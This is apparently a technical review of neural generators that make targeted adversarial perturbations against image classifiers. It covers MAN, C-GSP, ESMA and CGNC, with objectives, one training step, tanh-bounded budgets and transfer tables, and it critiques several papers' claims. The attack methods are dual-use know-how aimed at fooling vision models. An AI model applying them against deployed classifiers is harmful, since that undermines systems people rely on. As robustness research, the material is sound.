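# Class-conditional generators of targeted adversarial perturbations, and their transfer to unseen target classes

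## Targeted transfer attacks and the perturbation generator

A perturbation generator is a neural network that adds a small, bounded change to an image so that an image classifier mislabels it. The altered image is an adversarial example, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) defines as an input deliberately optimised to make a model err. A class-conditional generator also takes as input the wrong class that the classifier should report, so one network can target many classes. Researchers build such generators mainly to find out how easily classifiers can be fooled.

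### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

*Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its attack with pairs such as a photograph of a red fox and the class "dining table". Both classes are among the 1,000 in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train most of the classifiers in this field. An untargeted attack on the photograph succeeds if the classifier labels it as anything except "red fox", even "grey fox". A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier labels it "dining table", the target class that the attacker chose beforehand.

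A perturbation budget, written ε, caps the change to every pixel value, so the attacker cannot simply paste a table into the image. In symbols, ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x* is the altered one, and the ℓ∞ norm ‖·‖∞ gives the largest change to any single value. Most papers set ε to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Since the cap applies to each value separately, the attacker may change all of them at once, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values. In the 2017 contest that Kurakin and colleagues describe, budgets ran from 4 to 16, so the usual setting matches the largest budget used there.

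The classifier under attack is the victim model. Here the attacker knows neither its parameters nor, usually, its architecture, and cannot query it with trial images. Kurakin and colleagues call this "black box without probing". The attacker does know all the parameters of another classifier, the surrogate model. An attack on the surrogate itself is a white-box attack. Targeted transfer occurs when a perturbation made with the surrogate also leads the victim to output the chosen class. Some papers call the surrogate the "source" or "substitute" model, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.

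The usual measure is the targeted success rate, the share of perturbed images that the victim model assigns to the chosen class, averaged over the target classes. The survey's "fooling rate" is instead a share of only the images that fooled the surrogate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 perturbed images fool the surrogate and 450 of those also fool the victim. The fooling rate is then 50%, while the success rate over all images is 45% if none of the other 100 images fools the victim.

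### Attacks that optimise one image at a time

The older way to make a targeted perturbation is to compute it afresh for each image, in many small steps:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign( ∇J(xₙ, c) ) )

J is a loss that falls as the surrogate's confidence in the target class c rises. Its gradient ∇J gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The attack moves each value a fixed distance α in the opposite direction, and Clip then brings any value outside the budget back within it. With enough steps, this nearly always reaches the target on the surrogate, but transfer is harder. The team that won the targeted track of the 2017 contest saw none of its targeted examples transfer, and aimed its entry directly at several commonly used models instead.

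Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that a perturbation that works well on one classifier can fail on another because the attack relies on the surrogate's class boundaries, which differ from model to model. This hurts targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack on an image of a red fox succeeds if the model predicts any other class, but a targeted attack has to make a model the attacker has never examined predict a specific class, such as "dining table".

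In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), Zeng, Cui and colleagues also attributed failed transfer to a mismatch, visible in attention maps, between the image regions that the surrogate and victim rely on. Attention maps mark the regions that most affect a classifier's score for a class. The researchers computed them for an image they had perturbed towards "marmoset" using VGG-16 as the surrogate. VGG-16's score depended on a different part of the image from ResNet-50's, and the attack failed on all three victims they tried. Over 200 images, the surrogate's high-attention region covered on average only 25% to 38% of the victim's.

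Part of the failure, though, came from how people ran these attacks. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the surrogate gives the target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, note that the gradient of this loss with respect to the target's raw score, or logit, is p − 1. As p approaches 1, the gradient nearly vanishes and further steps achieve little. Their Logit attack uses the negative of the logit as the loss, which keeps this gradient constant at −1. They also ran it for 300 steps, where earlier work had typically stopped at 20 or fewer. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim, the Logit attack's success rate rose from 29.3% at 20 steps to 72.5% at 300, while the rate with cross-entropy rose from 26.9% to 42.6%.

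Even this stronger attack did badly in the comparison reported in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which introduced C-GSP, an early class-conditional generator that takes the target as a class label. The comparison used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives the targeted success rates of both attacks in percent. The Inception-v3 row is white-box, and the other rows are for victim models without defensive training.

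| Model under test | Logit attack | C-GSP |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (surrogate) | 99.6 | 93.4 |
| Inception-v4 | 5.6 | 66.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 6.5 | 66.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.7 | 41.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 3.0 | 46.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.8 | 40.0 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5 | 45.0 |
| Time per image | about 3,900 ms | about 15 ms |

The Logit column shows that a white-box success rate is a poor guide to transfer. It also understates what iterative attacks can now achieve, for two reasons. First, Inception-v3 is an unusually poor surrogate for them. Zhao and colleagues got only 5.3% from it to DenseNet-121, compared with 72.5% from ResNet-50 to the same victim. Second, the attacks have improved. Zeng and colleagues split the image into 16 blocks and, at each step, attack nine of them separately along with the whole image, so that at least one copy of the target may fall where the victim's attention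 lies. Combined with clean feature mixup, an iterative attack that blends in features from other images, this method reached 75.5% from ResNet-50, averaged over four victims and ten target classes. In the same test, Naseer and colleagues' generator method, TTP, which needs a separate network for each class, reached 59.8%, and a C-GSP generator for the ten classes reached 47.3%.

So generators no longer generally transfer better than iterative attacks. Iterative attacks remain weak when Inception-v3 is the source model, and the best combination that Zeng and colleagues tried there averaged 26.8% on random targets. Generators are still clearly faster, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The block attack runs 200 steps for every image it alters, with ten versions of the image in each step.

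### Training once, over many images

Training a generator takes extra time, but the trained network can then produce unlimited adversarial examples with little computation, as Kurakin and colleagues noted about an early version of the idea. Each new image needs one forward pass (one run through the generator), with no gradients and no further use of the surrogate.

The simplest kind is the per-class generator, a network trained for a single target class. Its general training objective is

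min over θ of E[ CE( F(x + G(x)), c ) ], subject to ‖G(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is a training image and G(x) is the perturbation that the generator makes for it, an array of the same size as the image. F is the surrogate, which outputs a probability for each class. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when F gives high probability to the target class c. The target class stays the same throughout. E is the average over the training images. Training changes only the generator's parameters, θ, and leaves the surrogate frozen. The objective doesn't use the true class of x, so the images need no labels.

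There are two common ways to keep the perturbation within budget. Naseer and colleagues clip the generator's output to within ε of the original image, whereas Yang and colleagues pass it through ε · tanh, which is smooth and always stays between −ε and ε. The loss also varies between methods. TTP, for instance, trains the generator to bring the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images close to its outputs for real images of the target class, instead of using cross-entropy.

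Generators probably transfer because their training objective averages over many images. An iterative attack can exploit any quirk of the surrogate that happens to work on one image, but a generator has to make changes that work on thousands. Adding genuine features of the target class is a plausible way to do that. Yang and colleagues tested this by taking perturbations that C-GSP had made with Inception-v3, stretching them to the full range of pixel values and feeding them to other classifiers without the images. Mean confidence in the target class was 0.46 for DenseNet-201, 0.44 for Inception-v4 and 0.35 for ResNet-152. It stayed below 0.01 for perturbations from MIM, an iterative attack that they ran for ten steps.

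That baseline is weak, however, and the contrast with iterative attacks is one of degree. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size and ran iterative attacks from random noise, recognisable features of the target class appeared there too. They also found that relying on such patterns is a disadvantage at small budgets, apparently because the patterns need larger perturbations. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim, TTP scored 79.6% against the Logit attack's 75.9% at ε = 16, but 37.5% against 44.5% at ε = 8.

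Per-class generators become impractical once there are many targets. Sun and colleagues put TTP's training at 13.1 hours per class on one graphics card. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take that card about a year and a half, for a single surrogate. A class-conditional generator, also called a multi-target generator, replaces the whole collection with one network. Yang and colleagues write its objective as

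min over θ of E[ CE( F(x + G(x, c)), c ) ], subject to ‖G(x, c)‖∞ ≤ ε

The formula is almost the same, except that c is now a variable. Each training step draws a batch of images and, independently, a random target class for each image. It runs the images and classes through the generator, adds the resulting perturbations to the images, passes the perturbed images to the surrogate, and adjusts θ to lower the loss. E therefore averages over both images and target classes.

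The class c also appears in two places. The loss uses it as the label the surrogate should predict, and G takes it as an input in the form of a target code. This code can be a vector with a 1 in the position of the wanted class, features computed from the class name, a latent from a diffusion model (an image generator's internal representation), or a picture of the target. Its form matters a good deal because the code is the generator's only information about which class the attacker wants.

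### Two test protocols

Most of the evidence on these generators comes from two experimental set-ups. Yang and colleagues established one of them to test such generators, using eight target classes from earlier work and 1,000 test images, for a total of 8,000 attacks for each pair of surrogate and victim. The images, known as ImageNet-NeurIPS, come from the 2017 contest. The organisers collected photographs that were not in any public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave 1,000 of these to the contestants for development, and these became the standard test set. All eight target classes are known classes, meaning that the generator trained on them as targets, so the protocol measures transfer to other models but not to other target classes.

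Sun and colleagues designed the other set-up to fill that gap. They train the generator with 200 ImageNet classes as targets, then test it with the remaining 800, the unseen classes, as targets on images from ImageNet's validation set. "Unseen" here means only that the generator was not trained on these classes. The surrogate had learned all 1,000, and there are stricter senses of the word. Sun and colleagues chose the 200 known classes with a procedure they developed to pick classes whose features differ as much as possible. In their comparison, a random choice gave clearly lower success rates on known classes.

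Success rates can be compared with two baselines. The first is the rate at which the classifiers assigned unperturbed images to the target class, about 0.02% in this second set-up. The second, more demanding baseline is the chance level, the success rate of an attack that ignores the target code. If such an attack always made the classifier predict one of K equally frequent targets, it would succeed 1/K of the time, or 12.5% with eight targets and 0.125% with 800.

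Rates from the two protocols are not directly comparable. C-GSP scores 41.6% on ResNet-152 with eight targets in the table above. Sun and colleagues, who call it HGN, report 55.68% on a ResNet-152 with 200 known targets. The second rate is higher despite the larger number of targets, but the surrogate was also changed from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, whose architecture is much closer to the victim's, and the test images and choice of targets were different. Any of these differences can change a rate by more than the effect under study.

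Results for the same attack can differ between papers even under a shared protocol. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the eight classes, the 1,000 images, the budget and the Inception-v3 surrogate. Its table lists C-GSP at 46.58% on Inception-v4 and 36.74% on Inception-ResNet-v2, while Yang and colleagues, who introduced C-GSP, report 66.9% and 66.6%. The figures for the other four victims match, although one of them, 46.4%, is listed under DenseNet-121 in the newer table and under DenseNet-201 in the original. The gap on Inception-v4 is large enough to reverse a ranking, because the generator that Fang and colleagues propose scores 59.43% there, which is above the C-GSP figure in their own table but below the one Yang and colleagues report. The safest comparisons are between rows of a single table, where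 one team ran every attack under the same conditions.

The usefulness of a shared generator depends on how much sharing reduces targeted transfer and whether the generator can target classes it never trained on. TTP beat C-GSP by 12.5 points in the test of Zeng and colleagues, which hints at the effect of sharing, but the two methods also differ in their training loss, so the gap cannot be attributed to sharing alone. As for unseen classes, the generator's objective averages over the training targets and does not constrain its output for any other class. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that earlier multi-target generators overfit to their training classes, and attributes this to their reliance on class embeddings, the vectors that represent the target inside the network.

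## Generators conditioned on a class label

The simplest target code is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the wanted class and 0 everywhere else. Any two one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the code for "red fox" is no closer to "grey fox" than to "viaduct". Because the code only identifies the class, the generator has to learn everything else about it from the surrogate during training.

*UPSET and ANGRI* (2017) introduced two early networks that generate perturbations for a chosen target class. UPSET takes only the target class and produces one fixed perturbation for it, which the attacker can add to any image. ANGRI also takes the image. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), both achieved high fooling rates on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), which have only ten classes each.

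### MAN and the 1,000 ImageNet classes

*Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to all of ImageNet with a Multi-target Adversarial Network (MAN). The paper presents MAN as the first single network to attack every class in a dataset, though ANGRI seems to fit that description on a smaller scale.

MAN's encoder shrinks the image to a feature map of C × H × W numbers. Each of the C channels is a grid that records how strongly one learned feature appears at each of H × W positions. A decoder later turns such a map back into a full-size image. The label enters between the two, and Han and colleagues tried two ways of adding it:

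- **Concatenation.** The network copies the one-hot vector, with its K entries, to every position of the grid. It stacks the resulting K × H × W block on the feature map, and a convolution reduces the K + C channels to C.
- **Recalibration.** A small two-layer network converts the one-hot vector into C numbers between 0 and 1, and each channel is multiplied by its own number. The target class thus determines which image features reach the decoder at full strength.

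The loss adds a penalty on the size of the perturbation to the usual cross-entropy:

CE( F(x*), c ) + α · ‖x* − x‖₂

The researchers tested MAN with every perturbation scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 10√N, where N is the number of values in the image. The ℓ2 norm ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so fixing it limits the total change rather than the change to any one value. For example, changing every value by 10 gives a norm of 10√N, and so does changing 1% of the values by 100. MAN's success rates are therefore not directly comparable with rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 16.

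The ImageNet test used 5,000 validation images with ten random target labels each. The table gives targeted success rates in percent, with white-box results in brackets.

| Surrogate and version | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, concatenation | (99.2) | 66.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| VGG-16, recalibration | (99.1) | 54.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-152, concatenation | 7.6 | 7.7 | 55.4 | (98.1) |
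| ResNet-152, recalibration | 5.8 | 6.1 | 49.7 | (98.2) |

One network of about 10 million parameters can learn 1,000 targeted attacks on a classifier it was trained against. The transferability that Han and colleagues describe as high is high only within an architecture family. Between VGG and ResNet models, the transfer rate never exceeds 7.7%. This is still far above the 0.1% expected by chance, so some information about the target carries over.

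They suspect that ImageNet has too many categories for targeted attacks to transfer well. That can't be the whole explanation, because C-GSP later reached 25.0% on ResNet-152 from an Inception-v3 surrogate with 1,000 possible targets, although it divided them among 20 generators. MAN's loss may also contribute, because its penalty favours the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which probably leaves little margin for a victim model with different class boundaries.

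Sharing one network between targets did not seem to hurt MAN's performance on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-32 as the surrogate and the same number of training iterations, the multi-target version reached 67.7% on VGG-16, compared with 58.7% for a version trained on one fixed target. Han and colleagues conjecture that competition between labels pushes the network towards more general features, though CIFAR-10 is a weak test of this because it has only ten classes.

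In *GAP++*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) inserted the label later in the network, just before the layers that enlarge the feature map to image size. They also used an all-zero label to request an untargeted attack. They tested only white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and conceded that transfer remained weak. In the table for five MNIST targets, white-box success ranges from only 11.6% to 13.3%, against a chance level of 10%.

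### One training step of C-GSP

Like MAN, C-GSP conditions its generator by concatenation, but it first converts the label into a short learned vector. It also replaces the ℓ2 penalty with a hard ℓ∞ limit and smooths the perturbation during training.

Suppose a training step pairs a photograph of a red fox with the target class "viaduct". The sizes of the feature map and latent vector in this example are illustrative, because Yang and colleagues describe the inner layers in general terms.

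1. The encoder turns the photograph, an array of 3 × 224 × 224 values, into a feature map of 256 × 56 × 56.
2. A mapping network, which consists of a small multi-layer perceptron and a normalisation layer, turns the one-hot vector of 1,000 entries into a latent vector w of 16 entries.
3. The generator copies w to every position of the grid, giving a block of 16 × 56 × 56.
4. It stacks this block on the feature map, giving 272 × 56 × 56.
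5. The decoder turns the result into an array f of 3 × 224 × 224, the same size as the photograph.
6. The perturbation is δ = 16 · tanh(f). The generator smooths it and adds it to the photograph.
7. The frozen surrogate assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 classes. If "viaduct" gets 0.02, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9.
8. The gradient of the loss runs back through the surrogate and δ into the generator, and the optimiser adjusts the generator's parameters to lower the loss.

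A batch contains 32 such pairs.

Steps 2 to 4 are simpler than they look. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a weight matrix just picks out one column, so the mapping network is in effect a learned table with one entry per class. And since the copied vector is identical at every position, the next convolution responds to it identically everywhere, except at the borders. The label therefore adds one constant to each output channel:

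output = A ∗ (feature map) + b(c)

Here A stands for the convolution's weights on the image features, ∗ for convolution, and b(c) for constants that depend only on the target class. The later, non-linear layers combine these constants with the encoder's image features. MAN's recalibration multiplies the channels instead of adding to them.

### Why tanh instead of clipping

Clipping removes the gradient for values outside the allowed range. If ε is 16, for example, raw pixel outputs of 19, 20 and 21 are all clipped to 16. The derivative at 20 is therefore zero, and the loss provides no gradient to bring that value back into range.

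With δ = ε · tanh(f), the derivative is

dδ/df = ε · (1 − tanh² f)

For ε = 16, this is 16 at f = 0, 6.7 at f = 1 and 1.1 at f = 2, where δ is already 15.4. The signal shrinks as the perturbation approaches the limit but never reaches zero.

Carlini and Wagner had made the same point about attacks on single images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They used a tanh to keep pixel values in the valid range and described this as smoothing clipped gradient descent so that it avoids getting stuck at the extremes. The same problem arises in training robot controllers. *NFPO* (2026) finds that hard clipping leaves samples without a gradient once they cross the boundary, which can stall or bias training.

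Tanh's advantage over clipping is probably smaller for generators. Carlini and Wagner optimised pixel values directly, so a clipped value got no gradient and stayed where it was. A generator's parameters affect all pixels of all images, so the gradient from values still inside the range can also move a clipped one. Tanh also flattens out, and at f = 5 its derivative is about 0.02% of its maximum. Yang and colleagues attribute part of C-GSP's lead over the per-class method CD-AP to the smooth projection. However, ESMA, a later label-conditioned generator, clips its output and still transfers better than C-GSP in its developers' tests.

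The smoothing in step 6 uses a 3 × 3 Gaussian kernel, which replaces each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Earlier work had found that smoothing helps against adversarially trained classifiers, whose training included adversarial examples. When Yang and colleagues smoothed CD-AP's perturbations only after training, its white-box success rate fell from 94.2% to 69.7%. C-GSP applies the kernel during training, so the generator can learn patterns that remain effective after smoothing, and its white-box success rate is 93.4%.

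### What the perturbations contain

The most direct evidence on why C-GSP's perturbations transfer comes from a test in which Yang and colleagues scaled them to the full range of pixel values and fed them to other classifiers without the images. Those classifiers still assigned substantial confidence to the target class, so the perturbations evidently contain features that several networks associate with it. The classifiers responded to perturbations from the iterative attack MIM as they would to noise, which is the expected result for perturbations that only exploit quirks of the surrogate.

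These features must come from the surrogate, since the training images have no labels. A further experiment supports this. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, generators reached 79.9% on DenseNet-201 when trained on ImageNet photographs, 70.3% when trained on everyday scenes from MS-COCO, and still 60.4% when trained on comic book pages. The comics set has 50,000 images, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million, so the drop may be due as much to quantity as to content. Training on random noise gave poor results even in the white-box setting, so the generator seems to need real images of some kind, though not images of the target.

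The test has limits as an explanation. Rescaling makes the pattern about eight times stronger than it is in the attack, where the photograph's own features also affect the classification. The confidences also don't match the attack's success very well. In the eight-target test, C-GSP's success rate was about 20 points higher on Inception-v4 than on DenseNet-201, although Inception-v4 classified the isolated patterns with slightly lower confidence. A classifier's similarity to the surrogate probably matters too. All these classifiers were also trained on the same ImageNet photographs, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the shared features could be true features of viaducts or just associations that networks learn from ImageNet.

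Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' argument that generators conditioned on one-hot vectors learn only the surrogate's class boundary. If that were strictly true, DenseNet-201 should not assign the isolated perturbations to their target classes. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes a milder, more plausible criticism, that a discrete one-hot code limits how much the generator can use prior knowledge about the target class.

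### ESMA and the case for easy samples

If transfer depends on features that classifiers share, the attacker would like to know which features of a class those are. Gao, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*, propose that they are the features of its most typical examples. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Classifiers trained on the same data agree most in the regions where a class has many training samples close together.
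2. A perturbation that moves an image towards such a dense region of the target class should therefore work on more classifiers.
3. Estimating density directly is impractical for images, which have too many dimensions.
4. Samples that a classifier finds easy tend to lie in dense regions, so the attacker can aim at those.

The Easy Sample Matching Attack (ESMA) uses a surrogate whose training stopped early, before it could fit every image equally well. For each training image, the attacker computes the surrogate's loss and the norm of the loss gradient, which measures how sharply the loss changes with the image. An image counts as easy if each is below its q-th smallest value in the image's class. The generator then learns to perturb other images so that the surrogate's output for them matches its output for an easy image of the target class.

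The main experiments and Gao and colleagues' released code both use q = 2. With that value, the selection rule as written keeps at most one image per class, and none if the image with the lowest loss doesn't also have the lowest gradient norm. The paper nevertheless describes selecting several.

ESMA also changes the target code. Before training the generator, it learns a vector, or embedding, for each class in a separate stage. The loss for this stage makes the distances and angles between embeddings resemble those between the surrogate's average outputs for the classes. When Gao and colleagues skipped this stage, training converged slowly and some embeddings clustered together, which made the targets less distinct. The embeddings stay fixed once trained, and in each residual block a small network converts the target's embedding into one number per channel, which the block adds to its feature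 map. C-GSP adds the same kind of target-dependent constant, but ESMA adds it in every residual block and starts from a code that reflects how the classes relate.

In a comparison on ten ImageNet classes, ESMA had a higher targeted success rate than C-GSP with all four surrogate models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ESMA averaged 51.8% over seven victim models, and C-GSP averaged 36.9%. With the other three surrogates, ESMA led by 5 to 10 percentage points.

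### Do ESMA's premises hold?

ESMA's better results don't show that the argument about density is correct, because ESMA also differs from C-GSP in its architecture, loss and embeddings. The steps of the argument need separate evidence.

Gao and colleagues support the claim that classifiers agree in dense regions with a toy experiment and a theorem. In the experiment, three small networks trained on 200 points from two overlapping clusters differed least where the points were dense. The theorem bounds the difference between two classifiers' average outputs over a neighbourhood, and the bound tightens as the number of training samples there grows. But two classifiers can have the same average and still disagree on individual images. The average also covers only natural members of the class, so the theorem doesn't apply to the images the attack produces, such as a photograph of a fox with a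 faint viaduct pattern.

The link between easy samples and density rests on a second theorem, that the loss falls faster in dense regions because each training batch contains more samples from them. The proof miscalculates the fraction of a batch that comes from a given region. If the region contains m of the dataset's n images, a batch of M images contains on average M·m/n of them, which is a fraction m/n of the batch, but the proof uses m/M. For a whole CIFAR-10 class, with 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, and a batch of 128, this gives 39 instead of 0.1. The theorem then subtracts a margin for chance, which is already 0.108 for a single training step at 95% confidence, so with the correct fraction the guaranteed speed-up is zero, though the intuition may well be right.

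If ESMA works by moving images into dense regions of the target class, the density around the images should rise markedly. Gao and colleagues measured this density for 450 images and sorted them into ten bins. The number in the upper five bins rose from 268 to 281 at ε = 8 and to 283 at ε = 16. This is a small shift for an attack that succeeds more than 80% of the time on several victim models.

They also tested the choice of samples separately from the generator, using iterative attacks on CIFAR-10. Attacks aimed at easy samples beat those aimed at random samples of the target class in all 18 comparisons, by about 1.5 points on average. Averaging may explain part of this gain, since the easy target was the mean output of several images. The average gain over ordinary cross-entropy, which aims at no particular sample, was only 0.3 points, with all success rates between about 11% and 20%.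 A later paper from the group, *Investigating Deep Watermark Security* (2024), restates the claim with the same experiment.

The results support one of the argument's predictions reasonably well. The argument depends on the surrogate and victim having learned from the same data, so ESMA should lose its advantage when they didn't. On two adversarially trained victims, whose training data included adversarial examples, C-GSP beat ESMA in seven of ten comparisons. The absolute rates warrant caution, though. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Gao and colleagues report 4.6% for C-GSP on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, where Yang and colleagues had reported 29.9% with a version of the same surrogate. The two teams used different targets and training images.

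The embeddings may explain more of ESMA's success than the easy samples do. In Gao and colleagues' ablation on ResNet-50, targeted transfer was significantly weaker without the pre-trained embeddings, however long the generator trained. Using a target code that carries some information about the class may therefore have helped most.

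## Generators conditioned on text features

ESMA uses a separate training stage to learn class embeddings that reflect how the target classes relate. A network that already links text to images can produce such embeddings from the class name alone. In 2024, Fang and colleagues used this idea to build their generator, CGNC (CLIP-guided generative network with cross-attention).

### CLIP and the case for text

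CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of two networks trained together on about 400 million captioned images. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. For image j in a batch, the training loss, which *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) sets out, has the form

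−log [ exp(s_jj / τ) / Σₖ exp(s_jk / τ) ]

Here s_jk is the similarity between the vectors for image j and caption k, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near captions from distant ones. The loss is small when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch. A corresponding term does the same for each caption across the images. To classify an image, the user puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a fox", encodes the phrases, and picks the one most similar to the image.

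This loss requires captions to lie near the images they suit, so captions that suit similar images tend to end up near each other, even though the loss never compares two captions directly. The embedding of "a photo of a red fox" should therefore be closer to that of "a photo of a grey fox" than to that of "a photo of a viaduct", whereas the one-hot vectors for these classes are all equally far apart.

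A class label contains no information about what the class looks like. Fang and colleagues argue that a text embedding adds what CLIP has learned from a far larger collection of images. The generator should then rely more on real features of the target and less on quirks of the surrogate.

The embedding probably gives the generator less information than this suggests. CLIP's image encoder links the embedding for "viaduct" to pictures of arches, but CGNC doesn't use that encoder. CGNC passes the perturbed images only to an ordinary surrogate classifier, so the generator still has to learn from the surrogate what each embedding stands for. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) instead builds the surrogate from both CLIP encoders, with the text embeddings of the target and other classes as its classes. CLIP's visual knowledge therefore reaches the attack through the loss.

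Similarity between related classes can't help much either when there are few targets. The eight standard targets include a sea lion, a barometer, a fig and a combination lock, which have little in common. Eight examples are also far too few to learn how embeddings correspond to appearance. The argument is more plausible for generators with many targets, and Fang and colleagues report a lead over C-GSP with up to 200 targets. Similarity would matter most for unseen classes, but text features turn out not to be enough for those.

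### How CGNC uses the text

CGNC keeps C-GSP's basic design, including its loss and its tanh limit on the perturbation. It changes the target code and where that code enters the network.

Suppose the photograph again shows a red fox and the target class is "viaduct". CGNC inserts the class name into the template "a photo of a {class}", and CLIP's text encoder converts the result into an embedding of 512 numbers. Training doesn't change the text encoder, so each class has one fixed embedding.

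Fang and colleagues concede that the word "photo" in the template may not suit stylised images, and suggest averaging over CLIP's eighty templates or learning the prompt. Class names can also be ambiguous, a problem that one-hot labels avoid. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and the template gives both the same embedding unless the attacker rewords one of them.

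A module called the VL-Purifier then reduces the 512 numbers to 16. It consists of fully connected layers with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The page for C-GSP's released code (ShawnXYang, *C-GSP*) also sets a length of 16 for the vector that the method learns from its labels.

Each class has a fixed embedding, which the trained purifier always maps to the same 16 numbers. This makes the purifier in effect a table with one row per class, like C-GSP's mapping network. Eight embeddings of 512 numbers are almost certainly linearly independent, so even a single linear layer could map them to any eight rows, apart from their overall scale. With eight fixed targets, text therefore doesn't let the purifier represent anything that labels couldn't, and can only affect which solution the training finds.

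The encoder, called the F-Encoder, concatenates these 16 numbers with the image features. C-GSP also uses concatenation, but only once. CGNC repeats it as the encoder shrinks the feature map, which combines the target with image features at several scales.

The decoder, called the CA-Decoder, enlarges the features back to image size. Its two cross-attention layers use the original 512-dimensional embedding, which has not passed through the purifier.

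### Attention over a single vector

Cross-attention lets one set of features draw information from another. Fang and colleagues use the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) · V

with Q = zW_q, K = eW_k and V = eW_v

The query Q comes from z, the decoder's features for the image. The key K and the value V come from e, the text embedding. The three W matrices are learned, and d is the length of each query and key vector. Attention compares each query with every key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

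This is useful when there are several keys. If every word of a long prompt had its own key and value, the parts of the decoder that handle the sky and the ground could draw on different words.

CGNC has only one embedding per image, and so only one key. Softmax over a single score s gives exp(s)/exp(s) = 1, whatever s is. The formula then reduces to

Attention(Q, K, V) = V = eW_v

The layer's output depends only on the target class, so it is the same at every position and for every photograph. The queries and keys have no effect on it, so W_q and W_k receive no gradient. If the layer adds its output to the decoder's features, as such layers usually do, the output is another target-dependent constant, much like the ones in C-GSP and ESMA.

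The formula as printed could also be read as letting each image attend to the prompts of all the others in the batch, because it gives Q, K and V one row per image. That would mix up the targets during training, so the notation is probably loose. At test time, both readings give the same result if all images in a batch share a target, because the values are then identical and their weighted average is again V.

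Cross-attention could still help, since C-GSP gives its decoder no direct access to the target code. ESMA also adds the code in many places, and it transfers better than C-GSP. But any benefit would come from where the code enters and from the extra parameters, not from different parts of the image attending to different parts of the text.

### Which parts produce the gain

Fang and colleagues tested versions of CGNC with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and the eight standard target classes. The table gives targeted success rates in percent, averaged over the victim models VGG-16, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-201.

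| Target code | Without cross-attention | With cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 57.4 | 54.7 |
| CLIP text | 59.2 | 65.4 |

Text alone adds only 1.7 points to the rate. Cross-attention lowers the rate by 2.7 points with labels but raises it by 6.3 with text. Text and cross-attention therefore seem to work only together, adding 8.0 points.

The 10.7-point difference in the right-hand column is the best evidence that text helps, and Fang and colleagues say it directly confirms the value of text information. It shows that the embeddings work better than one-hot vectors in this architecture, but it is less clear whether their meaning is the reason. With a single key, the cross-attention layer can produce any eight constants from either type of vector, so the gap must come from how training proceeds, or partly from chance, since the results include no repeated runs.

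Text embeddings also differ from one-hot vectors in ways unrelated to meaning. They have 512 non-zero entries instead of one, and they may have larger norms. They overlap, so a training step for one target also shifts the outputs for the others. A good control would give each class 512 random numbers, or swap the embeddings between classes, so that "sea lion" gets the one for "barometer". If the attack worked equally well, the meaning of the text would be irrelevant. Fang and colleagues report no such test, nor one that pairs cross-attention with a learned label embedding of the same length.

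Other design choices matter about as much as the text does. Removing the purifier lowers the average to 53.2%, below that of the version with neither text nor cross-attention. Removing the repeated concatenation lowers it to 61.5%. Fang and colleagues tried zero to four cross-attention layers and chose two because that worked best on VGG-16, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3. These models are also victims in the main results, so the reported benefit of cross-attention may be slightly too high.

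CGNC keeps more than half of its lead over C-GSP in this setting without text or cross-attention. On the same four victims, the figures that Yang and colleagues published for C-GSP average 47.4%, while CGNC averages 57.4% without either component and 65.4% with both. The reduced version still repeats the concatenation. CGNC's training also passes an altered copy of each training image through the generator and surrogate, and its learning rate is ten times higher than C-GSP's. No experiment separates the effects of these differences.

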